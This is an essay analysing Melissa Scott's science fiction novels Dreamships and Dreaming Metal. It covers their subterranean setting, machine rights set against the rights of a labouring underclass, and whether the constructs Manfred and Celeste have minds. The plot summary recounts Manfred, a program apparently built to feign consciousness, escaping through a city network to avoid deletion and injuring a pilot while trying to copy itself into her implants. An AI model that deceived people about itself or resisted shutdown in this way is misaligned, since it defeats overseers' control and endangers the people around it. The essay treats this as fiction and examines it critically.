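# Melissa Scott's Dreaming Metal and Its AI Musician

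## The world of the two novels and the case of Manfred (1992)

*Dreaming Metal* (Tor Books, 1997) is a science fiction novel by the American writer Melissa Scott in which a stage magician's second-hand computer asks for a name and becomes a musician. Scott, born in Arkansas in 1960, studied at Harvard College and earned her doctorate in Brandeis University's Comparative History program, according to the biography on StoryBundle's page for the novel. The book is a sequel to her *Dreamships* (1992) and takes place five years later in the same underground city, where people still argue about a machine named Manfred. Many of them had believed Manfred was a mind before an expert declared it a fake, and the characters in the second book remember this whenever someone makes a new claim that a machine can think.

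Some readers follow *Dreaming Metal* without having read the first novel. One Goodreads reader found nothing crucial missing, though another was halfway through before noticing that Dreampeace and Realpeace were different organisations. Dreampeace campaigns for machine rights, meaning legal rights for true AI (machines that really have minds). Realpeace is a militant organisation that fights for the planet's labourers and opposes machine rights, and its conflict with Dreampeace is hard to understand without knowing about Manfred.

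### Persephone

The planet Persephone is so hot and arid that its people live below ground. Liz Bourke, who reviewed both novels for Reactor, sorts the inhabitants into four groups. Coolies have limited rights and yanquis have more. Midworlders are fairly prosperous, and the rich underworlders occupy the lowest levels of the city, presumably because depth keeps out the heat. The novels use "coolie", a slur in ordinary English, as the everyday name for the labouring class.

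Most coolies are contract workers from another planet, Freya, and hold no citizenship. The label passes down through generations. In the excerpt at StoryBundle, one guitarist came from Freya as a small child with her draftee mother, while her bandmate, also a coolie, belongs to the third generation on Persephone. Celinde Fortune, the magician who narrates the scene, carefully pronounces the bandmate's name the coolie way and doubts that he can read more than the standard glyphs on the public news displays. Many people on Persephone are also deaf. According to a reader on Goodreads' *Dreamships* page, the first novel attributes this to a random mutation in a small population, and a reader of the sequel adds industrial work as a cause. Signing is ordinary enough that Fortune's yanqui cousin, Fanning Jones, signs a few words in the middle of a spoken remark.

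Reid (2021), in *Melissa Scott's Invisible Worlds*, counts both books among seven "cyberpunk/cyberfiction" novels that Scott published between 1992 and 2000, all centred on people from marginalised groups. The blog post *The hard problem of AI and other stories* (2016) says the two Persephone novels are about when a program counts as people and how its status compares with that of a racial underclass.

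The programs are constructs, which are sophisticated enough to talk and act much like people and are legally property. Starships depend on an advanced kind, the Spelvin construct, and the same Goodreads reader explains that nobody could fly a ship without one.

The reason lies in how ships travel faster than light. An engine called the Drive moves the ship from ordinary space into an alternate one. Human senses are no use there, so the pilot works in virtual reality, steering through a landscape that stands in for the space outside. The pilot chooses this landscape, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Dreamships*. Bourke, in Reactor, writes that the construct's job is to sustain the artificial reality the pilot uses to interpret the surroundings and navigate them. One Goodreads reader compares entering another pilot's landscape to sitting down at a colleague's desk and finding a weird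 trackball and a Dvorak keyboard. A reviewer in *Book Review of Dreamships* (2005) doubted that anybody could hold a consistent image in mind for hours, though the pilot does have the computer's help.

Scott's training as a historian may have something to do with this. When Thornton (2019) asked her about a different novel in *Interview with Melissa Scott (FINDERS)*, she brought up her doctoral dissertation on the models that early modern tacticians used to understand gunpowder weapons, especially the musket. She said those models provided useful scaffolding but also carried "inappropriate baggage." The pilot's landscape is a model of that sort. The pilot can steer by its hills and rivers, although the alternate space has none. One can read the crew's dealings with Manfred the same way, since treating a talking program as a person makes it easier to work with but proves nothing about what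 it is. This connection is an interpretation, and Scott did not draw it in the interview.

### The voyage to Refuge

At the start of *Dreamships*, the freelance pilot Reverdy Jian and her partners, Imre Vaughn and a man known as Red, agree to fly a custom-built ship for Meredalia Mitexi, a wealthy woman who wants to find her brother Venya. He is an almost legendary designer of constructs. According to the Kirkus review of the novel, Venya vanished soon after his employer, Kagami Ltd., suppressed his claim to have created true AI. The ship runs on Manfred, one of his constructs.

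Manfred helps fly the ship, and one Goodreads reader recalls it also following everybody around and chatting like a normal human being, in an interior full of odd, maze-like rooms that an artist had made by hand. Jian finds this unnerving because she is used to ships as plain transport. She also knows from experience what constructs are usually like, and Manfred is far more sophisticated than any she has worked with. Over the voyage, she becomes more convinced that it might be a mind.

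The crew easily finds Venya on the planet Refuge. Once aboard, Venya, who wrote the Manfred program, maintains that it is intelligent, but Meredalia, who also programs constructs, disagrees.

Neither is a disinterested witness. Meredalia has legal control of Manfred and means to dispose of it, though accounts of her plan differ. According to Kirkus Reviews, she plans to hand it over to Kagami. The *Book Review of Dreamships* says she intends to sell it to a large corporation, which would probably alter Manfred beyond repair in adapting it to a wide range of ships. In SF Reviews' *Dreamships* (2022), Manfred is capable of becoming conscious, and she wants her brother back so that he can trim it to prevent that. Under the first two accounts, her denial that Manfred has a mind could simply be her opinion, but under the third it counts for very little, because she presumably suspects that the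 capacity she wants removed is real.

According to a publisher's blurb reprinted in Risingshadow's *Dreamships* listing, Venya was a founder of Dreampeace as well as Manfred's designer. If so, his interest was political. A book-listing site is weak authority for a plot point, but the claim fits what comes later. Dreampeace existed before there was any machine for it to defend. Its members believed that true AI would arrive some day and wanted the law ready for it. Several readers have found this implausible. The reviewer in the *Book Review of Dreamships* could not see why so many people would become violent over a possibility, and an otherwise delighted reader on Goodreads wondered whether civil rights for machines could be a hot topic before the machines existed. Both objections are fair for the early chapters, but once Manfred appears, the movement has a test case.

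### Riots, a copy and an escape

The *Book Review of Dreamships* gives the fullest account of the rest of the plot and is the source for what follows unless another is named.

On the way home Venya sabotages the ship so that it cannot leave the alternate space, and eventually kills himself. The reviewer thinks his motive is to save Manfred from destruction. Jian and her crew find a way to bring the ship back to Persephone, and along the way she makes a private copy of Manfred, using stop-gap measures that damage the copy.

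At home the story becomes public at once, because Venya was famous and machine rights were already a sore subject. In the Manfred Riots, supporters of machine rights clash in the streets with unionised workers who want human rights settled first. The violence breaks out before anyone has established whether Manfred is true AI. Fortune, looking back in the excerpt at StoryBundle, explains that if it had been, and if Dreampeace had won full rights for it, most coolies would have had fewer rights than a construct. The political coolies had no doubt that Dreampeace would have won.

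Manfred manipulates the local network so that somebody downloads it and gives it to Jian, and after further mishaps and manipulations it ends up with the machine-rights campaigners. Jian, meanwhile, takes her own damaged copy to Lyardin, another brilliant programmer. Lyardin decides that enough of the program survives for her to judge it, and she concludes that Manfred is not intelligent. Venya had written it to act as if it were, to help the machine-rights movement.

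By now the authorities have the original more or less surrounded. In a last attempt to escape deletion, Manfred tries to download itself into the implants in the body of Jian, who has done the most to protect it. The attempt fails and injures her badly. She survives but needs artificial eyes.

### What Lyardin's finding rests on

Jian and Lyardin disagree about Manfred because they have looked at different evidence. Jian has heard it talk and flown with it, and can compare it with her experience of ordinary constructs. Lyardin has read the program and has a theory of why somebody wrote it that way.

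The second kind of knowledge can undo the first, and a little arithmetic shows how. A piece of behaviour should move an observer according to how much likelier it is from a machine with a mind than from one without. Suppose that nine minds in ten would chat with the crew as Manfred does, and only one ordinary construct in a hundred. Then the chatting multiplies the odds in favour of a mind by ninety, and Jian would be stubborn to ignore it. Now suppose that a designer of genius set out to make a mindless program chat in exactly that way. The behaviour becomes about as likely from the fake as from the real thing, the multiplier drops to roughly one, and all those conversations tell her next to nothing. (The figures are only an illustration; there are none in the novel.)

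This makes Manfred a hard case for anyone who judges by behaviour. More conversation would not have helped Jian, because Venya had prepared for it.

SF Reviews complains that Jian "rather jumped to her conclusion on remarkably sparse evidence". This is a fair comment on her reasoning, since she was wrong according to Lyardin's finding, but it is less persuasive as a complaint about the book. A story about a false alarm needs someone to be taken in, and both Kirkus Reviews and the *Book Review of Dreamships* describe a belief that forms gradually over a long flight. Jian acted on that belief by protecting Manfred from a sale that might have destroyed it, which is a defensible thing to do for something that only might be a person. Her evidence was probably good enough for that, but much too thin to justify granting Manfred the legal standing that Dreampeace had in mind.

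The other objection is that everyone in the novel accepts Lyardin's word. The *Book Review of Dreamships* remarks drily that they might have sought a second opinion. They had reason to, since she was one expert working from a damaged copy, and her answer suited everybody who wanted the riots to stop. How much the damage matters depends on what she found. If she found routines for feigning a mind, the missing parts are unlikely to change the conclusion. If she merely found no sign of a mind, the sign might have been in the part that Jian failed to copy. The review gives her conclusion but not her analysis.

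The reasoning, at least as the reviewer reports it, also has a gap. Venya's purpose means that Manfred's behaviour no longer counts as evidence for a mind, but it does not show that there was no mind. A programmer could set out to build an imitation and get more than he intended. He could also sincerely believe in a machine that he had coached to make a good impression. A multiplier of one leaves an observer with whatever she thought of constructs before she met Manfred. To conclude that Manfred has no mind, Lyardin would need evidence from inside the program.

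Manfred's escape shows intelligence in the plain sense of the word. After its designer is dead, the program improvises, getting itself out through a city's network and from one set of hands to another. The dispute on Persephone is over whether Manfred has a mind that the law ought to protect, though reviewers tend to use "intelligent" and "sentient" for both qualities. Its flight from deletion does not settle the dispute, since a mind might flee because it wanted to live, but a thorough imitation of a person would flee too.

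The novel does not pursue any of this. One Goodreads reader concluded that it raises the nature of consciousness but never addresses it, and that the machine is really a foil for a story about class and human rights. The reviewer in the *Book Review of Dreamships* was annoyed that Jian wakes from her injuries with no new feelings on the subject. Scott's account of her interests partly explains this. She told Thornton that she was drawn to the position of a genuine AI in a world where some human beings lack the rights it would receive.

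By the time of *Dreaming Metal*, most people on Persephone consider it settled that Manfred was not a true AI. In the StoryBundle excerpt, Fortune mentions in passing that Manfred turned out to be "just another construct, a clever mimic of true AI". Reviewers of the sequel were less sure. Publishers Weekly's 1997 review introduces Jian as the pilot "who was nearly murdered by an AI", without mentioning that anyone had concluded otherwise. Kirkus Reviews takes a middle position, calling Manfred a "near-intelligent, murderous construct", and a reader on Goodreads uses the term "near-AI".

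## How a stage computer becomes the musician Celeste (1997)

Scott tells *Dreaming Metal* through three alternating characters, and each section opens with its character's name. Two are new: Celinde Fortune, a stage illusionist, and her cousin Fanning Jones, who runs the visual effects for a band called Fire/Work. The third is Reverdy Jian, still a pilot and still shaken by what happened with Manfred. Kirkus Reviews notes that Fortune and Fanning both narrate in the first person, and two Goodreads readers remark that the book also uses the third person, presumably for Jian. The reviewer at the blog Randomalex (2013) found each character's voice distinct, while a Goodreads reader thought the cousins sounded alike at first and advised others to watch for the names.

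No chapter is told from the point of view of Celeste, the computer that becomes a musician. Even one such page would have settled whether Celeste has a point of view. Readers instead have to judge it from what three human characters see and hear, much as Jian had to judge Manfred.

### The magician, the band and the Empire

Publishers Weekly calls Fortune the top stage magician on Persephone, famous for both her complex illusions and the grace she gives her robots. The robots, called karakuri after the Japanese word for mechanical puppets, are lifelike, computer-controlled mannequins, and the act plays on how hard it is to tell them from people. Even so, Fortune spends her days inventing illusions and looking for somewhere to perform them, according to Marsha Valance's review in VOYA, a magazine for librarians who work with teenagers.

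She controls the show from inside her costume. In the excerpt at StoryBundle, she reaches under the sleeve of her conjurer's robe and presses a spot between the bones of her forearm, where a control disk hardens. When she turns it up, coloured control bars and the hot pink dots of transmitters fill the theatre lobby, so bright that she has to dim them to see the faces of the people she is talking to. Fanning wears a simpler version of the same suit.

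The lobby belongs to Tin Hau, one of the city's Empires, which are theatres with mixed bills. The Randomalex reviewer takes these bills to include everything from rock music to vaudeville, or their future equivalents. Many British variety theatres were also called Empires. Tin Hau has guards in blue-and-gold livery and a senior stage manager, who is setting up the matinee when the excerpt begins. When bad news arrives, a hand-drummer, a lottery-reader and a minder edge closer to listen.

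Fire/Work plays there too. Fortune finds it unusual that both of its guitarists are coolies, and just as unusual that their effects player, Fanning, is a yanqui. People on Persephone call this kind of mixed music fusion. The most famous fusion band is Hati. According to one Goodreads reader, Fire/Work is still struggling to write its first full-length album.

### Two machines and a name

Kirkus Reviews gives the fullest account of how Celeste comes about. Fortune wants to upgrade her magic act and needs another Spelvin construct, the kind of program that flies starships, and an exceptionally powerful one. She asks for help from Fanning, who knows Jian. Jian owns a construct with the model name SHYmate 294, feels uneasy about it and has decided to sell it. Fortune buys it and links it to her existing equipment, and the combination immediately asks for a name.

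Fortune works with constructs for a living, so she presumably knows what an ordinary set-up routine looks like. A less experienced buyer might have supplied a name and thought no more about it, since plenty of household software prompts a new owner for one. Several Goodreads readers report that Fortune comes to believe this construct is genuinely intelligent.

The Spelvin construct's request for a name of its own may also contain a joke. American theatre programmes traditionally print "George Spelvin" in place of the name of an actor who wants to stay anonymous or is playing two parts. If Scott had this in mind when she named the Spelvin constructs, the request is like a bit player's request to be credited.

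Sources differ on whether the construct was already remarkable when the magician Fortune bought it from Jian. Scott's own page for the novel describes it as "something different", and Athena Andreadis's curator's note at StoryBundle suggests that it may have become conscious. These accounts imply that Jian sold Fortune a mind, or most of one. Kirkus Reviews places the change at the moment when Fortune makes the link, and Publishers Weekly credits her with creating the program.

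Jian's unease is weak evidence that the SHYmate was already odd, because after Manfred she would probably have felt uneasy about any construct that was a little too good at conversation. The speed of the change does not help much either. The two systems may have produced a mind as soon as Fortune joined them, or the SHYmate may have had one all along and shown no sign of it until somebody connected it to a stage.

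A Goodreads reader who has read the book many times wrote in June 2011 that Fortune is a surgical "save" of conjoined twins, and linked this to the many selves in her art. Neither the reviewers nor Scott's page mentions this, and the same reader describes the planet's other settlers as Celtic, which nobody else does. If the reader is right about Fortune, Scott paired a machine made from two systems with a woman whose body was once joined to another, but the parallel shouldn't be relied on without confirmation.

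### How many bodies Celeste has

Celeste is a program that seems to use several bodies. Valance writes that Fortune's special effects work through Celeste, and the act has a troupe of karakuri, so the program presumably moves several of them during a show.

It is less certain how Celeste plays with Fire/Work. It could use one of the karakuri to play an instrument, or send sound straight into the band's equipment without using a body. The reviewers who mention the music do not explain. The cover picture on Scott's page shows a silver mask with billowing black hair, floating over a city. This may be meant to be Celeste, which would suggest a single face, but cover art is poor evidence about a plot.

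Which body belongs to Celeste matters less than it might seem. Fortune already moves a stage full of figures, and the audience still knows that she is the magician. Celeste is in a similar position, as a musician who can work through several bodies or through none in particular.

### Making music on Persephone

Much of the praise from readers is for how the novel shows its characters at work. One Goodreads reader considers the portrayal of the creative process Scott's greatest skill, and notes that Fortune and Fanning keep trying to extend their abilities during a terrorist campaign. Another liked watching both of them at their craft in real time. A third found the details of Fortune's illusions fascinating and, despite having no knowledge of music, followed Fanning's music through the emotions in it.

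Gavin Smith, a Goodreads reader writing in 2022, considers a scene of musical composition the best in the novel, and all the more remarkable because readers can only imagine the melodies. He does not identify the composer, so his comment is not evidence about Celeste in particular. It does suggest that Scott focused on describing how people compose a piece of music and left its sound to the reader's imagination.

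Many of Persephone's people are deaf and could not hear Fire/Work either, and music there has adapted. Hati's best-known member, Micki Tantai, was its lead sign dancer, who, judging by the title, turned signed language into dance. Fortune calls him the band's "main face", the position a lead singer would have elsewhere. The visual effects Fanning runs presumably matter in a similar way, because deaf audience members can follow them. According to the June 2011 reader, some of the musicians are deaf themselves and take in music through technology or sign.

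On Persephone, it would be awkward to argue that a computer cannot really play music because it only processes signals and does not hear. The same argument would exclude a deaf musician who follows the band through a device, and nobody at Tin Hau would accept that. If music can reach a performer through light, gesture or a machine, then having no ears does not disqualify Celeste, although applying this reasoning to Celeste is an interpretation. Celeste might still lack something else, such as any experience of what it plays.

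### From playing to having a mind

Celeste loves to play music, according to Kirkus Reviews, and jams with Fire/Work. In a December 2025 Goodreads review, a reader said they cried over the book and wrote, "She just wants to play music".

Fortune bought a construct to manage a magic act, which takes timing, coordination and some grasp of what looks alive. The job does not require an interest in playing with someone else's band, but Celeste plays with one anyway. The natural explanation is that it wants to, and if it really wants something, it has a mind.

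The quality of the music hardly matters to this argument. A construct that can imitate conversation could presumably imitate a guitar part, and if Fanning finds the result moving, that describes Fanning's response rather than the construct. Although jamming looks more impressive than a recital because Celeste has to respond to unexpected playing, conversation is also unpredictable, and Manfred managed that. Writing about the earlier novel in *Melissa Scott*, Zweig (1993) observed that a program that comes across as a person counts as intelligent by some definitions, and that Scott was clearly aware of those definitions' weaknesses. The same weaknesses apply when a program is judged intelligent because it comes across as a musician.

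So the argument depends on Celeste wanting something. The case for her is stronger than the case for Manfred, because Venya's plan could explain his behaviour without a mind. Nobody had such a plan for Celeste; Fortune wanted a better magic act, Jian wanted to be rid of a construct, and neither stood to gain from a machine that liked music. Behaviour that a machine's makers had no reason to build in is harder to dismiss as their trick.

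Still, the claim that nobody designed Celeste to seem alive is true only of the combination of a construct and Fortune's equipment. Any construct can pass for a person up to a point, and the equipment is built to make mannequins look alive. Connecting them would be likely to produce a convincing imitation of a person, even without a mind. This would explain the request for a name quite well, since a stage character needs one. Publishers Weekly attributes the robots' grace to Fortune, and an observer would struggle to tell how much of Celeste's charm came from years of Fortune's work already stored in the system.

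The music is harder to explain this way. A program whose only job was to make puppets seem alive could do that in the magic act, where it had puppets. It may have picked up music as one more lifelike habit, because Tin Hau is full of bands. To tell whether Celeste likes music or is only keeping up an illusion, Fortune would need to know whether it plays when there is nobody to impress, and what it will give up to keep playing. Celeste eventually leaves the magic act to join Fire/Work, which is at least some evidence of a preference, since running that act was its job.

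### Seeing what is not there

In her review for Reactor, Liz Bourke connects the doubt about Celeste with the setting. She writes that theatre is the art of making people see something that isn't there, and that music makes them feel for something that could be there but is not quite tangible. This gives some poignancy to the characters' question of whether the AI is real or they are seeing more than there is.

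Fortune's audiences know that the karakuri are machines, but they willingly respond to them as living dancers, and would do so whether or not anything was going on inside. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from art, because an audience's reaction to Celeste on stage is then very weak evidence that anything is going on inside the machine.

Fortune's skill as a magician is little help in judging whether the computer is an AI. Conjurers have often been good at exposing frauds because they know how the tricks work, but here no other person is deceiving her. If anyone is misleading Fortune, she is misleading herself. Like Venya and his sister before her, she has a stake in the answer. A Goodreads reader recalls that she quickly grows to like the possible AI and does not want to give it up to anyone.

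Bourke's point is limited, however, because a performance does not show that there is nobody behind it. Human performers play characters and are still people. In 2016, when Lauren asked Scott in *Dreaming Metal Author, Melissa Scott* where new readers should begin, Scott described coming out in the 1980s, in a community whose play of masks and personas fascinated her. She called it "at once deadly serious, self-protective, and a bravura delight", and said that it still informed her work. People in that community wore masks partly because it was dangerous to be seen. Scott was speaking about her fiction in general and did not mention Celeste, so applying the remark to a machine is an interpretation. But Celeste could also be destroyed if people recognised what it is, and a stage act would be a sensible place to hide.

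### An accident instead of a design

The Randomalex reviewer asks whether machine intelligence would need deliberate human effort or could develop by accident, and thinks Scott offers suggestions and a few answers but nothing definitive. The two novels do lean toward accident. Venya's deliberate work produced only an imitation, if Lyardin was right, and the better candidate for machine intelligence appears when a magician connects some second-hand equipment.

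An accident removes the suspicion that somebody staged the evidence, but it also makes faults more likely. Two systems that nobody built to work together may behave strangely, and on a planet with a great many constructs, some of that behavior will look like a sign of life. A request for a name could be one example. A lasting attachment to music would be an odd fault, although a program could get stuck on music as it could on anything else.

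Celeste's accidental origin also makes the case harder to investigate. Lyardin could read Manfred's program and work out what Venya had been trying to do. An expert who examined Celeste would find a used construct, some stage equipment and a link between them, but nobody had installed any of it to create or fake a mind. Unless she knew how to recognize a mind from its program, she would have to judge Celeste by behavior, which is the mistake Jian had already made with Manfred.

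## Machine rights, workers' rights and how the novel ends

Early in *Dreaming Metal*, somebody shoots Micki Tantai, the lead sign dancer of the band Hati. In the excerpt at StoryBundle, Fortune and the band Fire/Work hear the news in the lobby of the Tin Hau theatre. Jaantje Dhao, a member of Fire/Work, saw a clip on a public display outside a station. Tantai was arriving to dance at a benefit for a girl who had been beaten up a few days before. As he got out of his car, the crowd swirled, a small man jumped out of it, and Tantai went down. Dhao could see a gun in the slow-motion replay, which alarms everyone in the lobby because the city mostly keeps guns out.

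Niantai Li, the guitarist who came from Freya as a small child, immediately blames Realpeace. Some newscasters are speculating as well, but nobody has claimed the attack. A drummer asks whether the gunman wore a sarang, the Freyan garment that political coolies adopted after the Manfred Riots and that Realpeace uses as a badge. She is plainly a midworlder, and she is more or less asking Dhao, a coolie, whether a coolie did it. He looks away and says he couldn't see.

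Reviewers who had read the whole book treat Realpeace's guilt as settled. Publishers Weekly calls the shooting an assassination and describes Hati as a band known for supporting AI rights. In the excerpt, support for AI rights is Tantai's own opinion, and it was one of the reasons Hati had split up. Kirkus Reviews says Realpeace bombs the band, which is either a mistake or a reference to a later attack.

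Realpeace objected to a man like Tantai because he was a coolie who supported machine rights, and because he was famous for fusion, the mixed music that Realpeace considered bad for coolies.

### Realpeace's argument

Fortune summarises the case against machine rights while thinking back to Manfred. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most coolies on Persephone are contract labourers from Freya and are not citizens.
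2. If a true AI appeared, Dreampeace would win full rights for it.
3. The machine would then stand above most coolies in law.

The second step is a political forecast, which Fortune calls "an article of faith" among the political coolies. She also overstates the conclusion when she says coolies would have had fewer rights than "the constructs", since an ordinary construct would presumably have stayed property. But programs are easy to copy, as Jian showed when she copied Manfred in flight. If every copy of a mind counted as a person, one successful test case could lead to any number of new citizens, while Dhao's family has been on the planet for three generations.

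If the forecast is right, a government that gave a new machine the standing it had withheld from those families would be doing them an injustice, even if the machine deserved that standing. The government could no longer use the excuse that extending rights is slow and difficult, because it would have just done it. People could resent that without disliking machines.

Denying a machine rights wouldn't necessarily help the coolies. If a court took away Manfred's rights, a coolie without citizenship would still lack it. Philosophers call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-off party loses something and nobody gains. Realpeace's argument needs another premise, perhaps that politicians have limited patience for reform and that whichever cause comes second will wait a very long time. The unionised workers in the Manfred Riots, who wanted human rights settled first, may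 have reasoned this way. This reasoning is a decent argument for delaying machine rights, but not for refusing them permanently.

Publishers Weekly gives Realpeace another motive, saying the group sees anything resembling AI as a threat to the livelihood of the masses. This motive is hard to reconcile with opposition to machine rights. A construct's owner pays it no wages, and it cannot quit. If it were legally a person, it could ask for pay or refuse work, so human labourers could compete with it more easily. A coolie who fears for his job therefore has good reason to want fewer constructs, but little reason to want the existing ones kept as property.

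In the 1870s and 1880s, many American unions campaigned to keep out Chinese labourers, then insulted as "coolies", instead of organising them. The unions accused them of driving down wages. On Persephone, the people called coolies are the ones trying to shut someone else out. Scott may have intended the irony, but this is an interpretation.

### Tantai's answer

Tantai held that machine rights and coolie rights were "two sides of the same coin". Fortune considers him one of the few sane voices on the subject and insists that he never belonged to Dreampeace. She does not give his reasons, but some can be reconstructed. Under Persephone's law, a labourer's status depends on his home planet and contract, and a machine's depends on who paid for it, regardless of whether either is a person. If being a person is enough to earn rights, coolies have already earned them and a true AI would too. If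 a coolie argues that a machine can have no rights because somebody acquired it to do a job, an employer could easily use the same argument against him.

Two causes can share a principle and still advance at different speeds. Dreampeace could win its case for the machine and then stop campaigning. Tantai's position answers Realpeace only if the law changes for both groups together. One Goodreads reader describes the coolies as opposed to any machine rights greater than their own, which suggests that many might have accepted equal rights.

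Realpeace would probably have refused. According to Fortune, it also opposes the Provisional Government and wants a return to the homeworld. People who plan to leave have little reason to want a citizenship they would share with machines. For Realpeace's leaders, Tantai was arguably a worse problem than Dreampeace. They could dismiss Dreampeace as outsiders who cared more about programs than workers, but Tantai was a much-loved coolie.

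The coin metaphor also leaves out a difference in certainty. Everyone knows that coolies exist and are people, but nobody on Persephone has yet established that any machine is a person. This is a reason to address the coolies' rights first, though it would weaken as soon as a convincing machine appeared.

In the 2019 interview with Thornton, Scott said she didn't think there was much debate left about AI rights as such, since quite a few stories had already covered the subject, and earlier ones had covered the rights of apes genetically altered to be intelligent. She saw a vague consensus that beings past some threshold of intelligence should count as people, though she expected furious argument about where the threshold lies. She was drawn to the Persephone books by the problem of a "genuine AI, an obvious person" living among human beings without its rights, which she called a source of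 "fascinating social tension".

Manfred never forced anyone to decide whose rights came first. Once Lyardin had declared it a fake, people on Persephone could drop the question unanswered. Celeste brings it back, assuming Scott meant Celeste when she spoke of an obvious person. Scott did not use the name, and her characters find Celeste's personhood much less obvious than she does.

### Whether the anger makes sense

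Kirkus Reviews (1997) complained that it was hard to "grasp what the terrorists are all fired up about". A month later, Publishers Weekly praised the novel's treatment of workers. Its reviewer compared the book with Isaac Asimov's early robot stories and judged that Scott understood better than Asimov how new technology affects working-class people.

The comparison is fair to the early stories. Most follow engineers and other company staff working out why a robot is misbehaving. In the opening pages of *I, Robot* (1950), which collects them, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin covers the labour unions' opposition in part of one sentence. Asimov did better in his novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), in which a robot takes a young man's job and city people riot over robots. Even there, the workers mainly complain about being replaced. If Publishers Weekly is right, Scott's coolies fear both being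 replaced and being outranked by their replacements.

As for the complaint in Kirkus Reviews, Fortune explains the coolies' grievance clearly in one paragraph of the excerpt, though a reader could still miss it. The grievance makes most sense to someone who knows what happened with Manfred, and the Randomalex reviewer, who had skipped *Dreamships*, took a while to work out who held which grudge. Realpeace also mixes its demand for rights with hostility to fusion and a plan to go home, so it can be hard to tell which of these a given attack is meant to serve.

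The novel also has no narrator from Realpeace, so readers see the movement mostly as performers see it, through threats and bad news. Liz Bourke observes in Reactor that the narrators, Fortune, Fanning and Jian, are all just trying to live their lives and do the right thing within the limits of the possible, and that none of them sets out to change the world. Li and Dhao bring coolies close to the centre of the story, but they are poor advocates for Realpeace because it disapproves of their music. The reviewer who complained may have understood why coolies were angry but not why anyone would kill over it, and on that narrower point the complaint seems reasonable.

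### The fire at Tin Hau

For a while, Fortune's best protection is that Realpeace doesn't know how intelligent her new program is, which Publishers Weekly calls lucky. According to Kirkus Reviews, Realpeace later finds out what is going on and sets Tin Hau on fire, but Celeste "saves the day" and afterwards joins Fire/Work with Fortune's blessing.

The review does not explain how Celeste saves the day, but the excerpt shows what tools it would have had. Fortune's act gives her access to the theatre's lower-grade security system, and Celeste runs the act, so it could perhaps have watched parts of the building and displayed warnings in light, which would matter in a theatre where many people cannot hear an alarm. It could also have sent karakuri where a person could not safely go. This is guesswork about what a stage computer might do in a fire, and Scott may have written something quite different.

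The June 2011 Goodreads reader, who knows the book well, comes closer to explaining the act, writing that the composite computer does something that defines the difference between artificial and human intelligence, and that it has to do with "altruism and history". The post does not mention the fire, but it most likely refers to the rescue. If so, this reader saw the rescue as the moment when Celeste shows itself to be more than a construct.

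Anyone who programs a machine to move heavy mannequins around live performers will program it to avoid hurting people, so a rescue that only followed from those precautions would be weak evidence of a mind. The rescue would be stronger evidence if Celeste had given something up, for instance by staying connected to burning equipment or by revealing its abilities to people who wanted to destroy it. Altruism means making a sacrifice for someone else's sake, and neither Kirkus Reviews nor the 2011 reader identifies one.

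Scott seems to have written the scene as a contrast to the end of *Dreamships*, where Manfred badly injures Jian while trying to save itself. Celeste protects the people around it, though its own existence is presumably at risk. The contrast doesn't prove which of them had a mind, since a program could be selfish or helpful with or without one. But it gives Celeste's neighbours a reason to trust it, which in practice people may need more than a theory of consciousness.

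Heroism is an awkward basis for rights, though. In 2018 France gave citizenship to Mamoudou Gassama, an undocumented Malian migrant, after he climbed a Paris apartment block to rescue a dangling child. Few people begrudged him this, but other undocumented migrants were no better off. If Celeste had to save a theatre to count as a person, it met a standard that no citizen of Persephone has to meet, and the next machine might never get the chance. The same would be true of a coolie who won citizenship by pulling somebody out of the fire.

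### A place in the band

At the end of the novel, Celeste gets a place in Fire/Work. The other musicians accept it as one of them, and Fortune lets it go despite her attachment to it. The musicians know Celeste and have played with it, so they can recognize it without a court or an expert report. If they are wrong about its consciousness, their mistake won't do much harm.

Legal recognition would bind people other than Fortune, hold even if she changed her mind, and give Celeste some protection against a thief or a creditor. Her blessing does none of this. Constructs are property, Fortune bought the SHYmate from Jian, and none of the reviews mentions a transfer or a release. Unless the novel contains one, she presumably still owns Celeste, or at least most of it, when it joins the band. Celeste may have chosen freely to join, but it needed its owner's permission, much as a contract labourer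 needs a release before changing employers.

Li may be in a similar position. She came to Persephone with a draftee mother and may well not be a citizen, yet she is a full member of Fire/Work alongside the yanqui Fanning. Even before Celeste arrived, the band treated people of different legal status as equals. With Celeste in the band, a coolie and a machine have the same standing, which is close to what Tantai wanted for the whole planet. The reviewers do not draw this connection.

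Perhaps few people on Persephone know about the discovery. Terence, a Goodreads reader writing in September 2024, liked that after all the grand talk about technology "a choice is made and the revolutionary discovery is hidden". He does not say who makes the choice or who is kept from knowing. Fortune knows, the band almost certainly knows because it plays with Celeste, and Jian has probably guessed. Realpeace had learned enough to set fire to a theatre, so the discovery must be hidden from the general public, unless the militants believe that the fire destroyed the machine. Another Goodreads reader mentions shady and possibly powerful people who seem to be after the computer, which would be another reason for secrecy.

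Because Celeste stays secret, it doesn't become the next Manfred, with crowds fighting in the streets over what it is. Dreampeace also gets no test case, so no machine gains rights before the coolies do. But the coolies gain nothing from this either, as far as the reviews show, and Celeste has no legal claim if someone steals it. One Goodreads reader saw the ending coming and "felt like I was waiting for more". In the interview with Thornton, Scott said she wants to see choices and their consequences play out on both societal and personal levels. Celeste's choice affects a magician and a band, but the law on Persephone apparently hasn't changed since the shooting.

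## How the book has been read, from 1997 to 2026

Tor published *Dreaming Metal* in hardcover in July 1997, and the trade reviewers respected it but were not very excited. Kirkus Reviews found the militants puzzling and called the book "solid and worthy but long-winded, offering few new insights". Publishers Weekly preferred Scott's understanding of workers to Asimov's. It said that fans of high-speed action might find the detail about the characters' lives a bit slow, but recommended the book to anyone who likes "thoughtful, idea-driven SF".

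Booksellers' pages now quote a sentence or two from several other reviews. StoryBundle, which sells themed sets of ebooks, quotes five, including those from Booklist, Locus and Analog. Booklist's reviewer found the novel intriguing, noted that it links machine rights to those of "any aggrieved minority", and saw poetry in its technical passages. The Locus reviewer liked that people go on working and having unhappy love affairs amid the bomb threats, and thought this made the book science fiction instead of one more adventure story. Analog's reviewer said the book offered something for literary analysts and plenty for everyone else. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they don't show what the reviewers disliked. Quoting only "solid and worthy" from the Kirkus review, for example, would leave out its criticisms.

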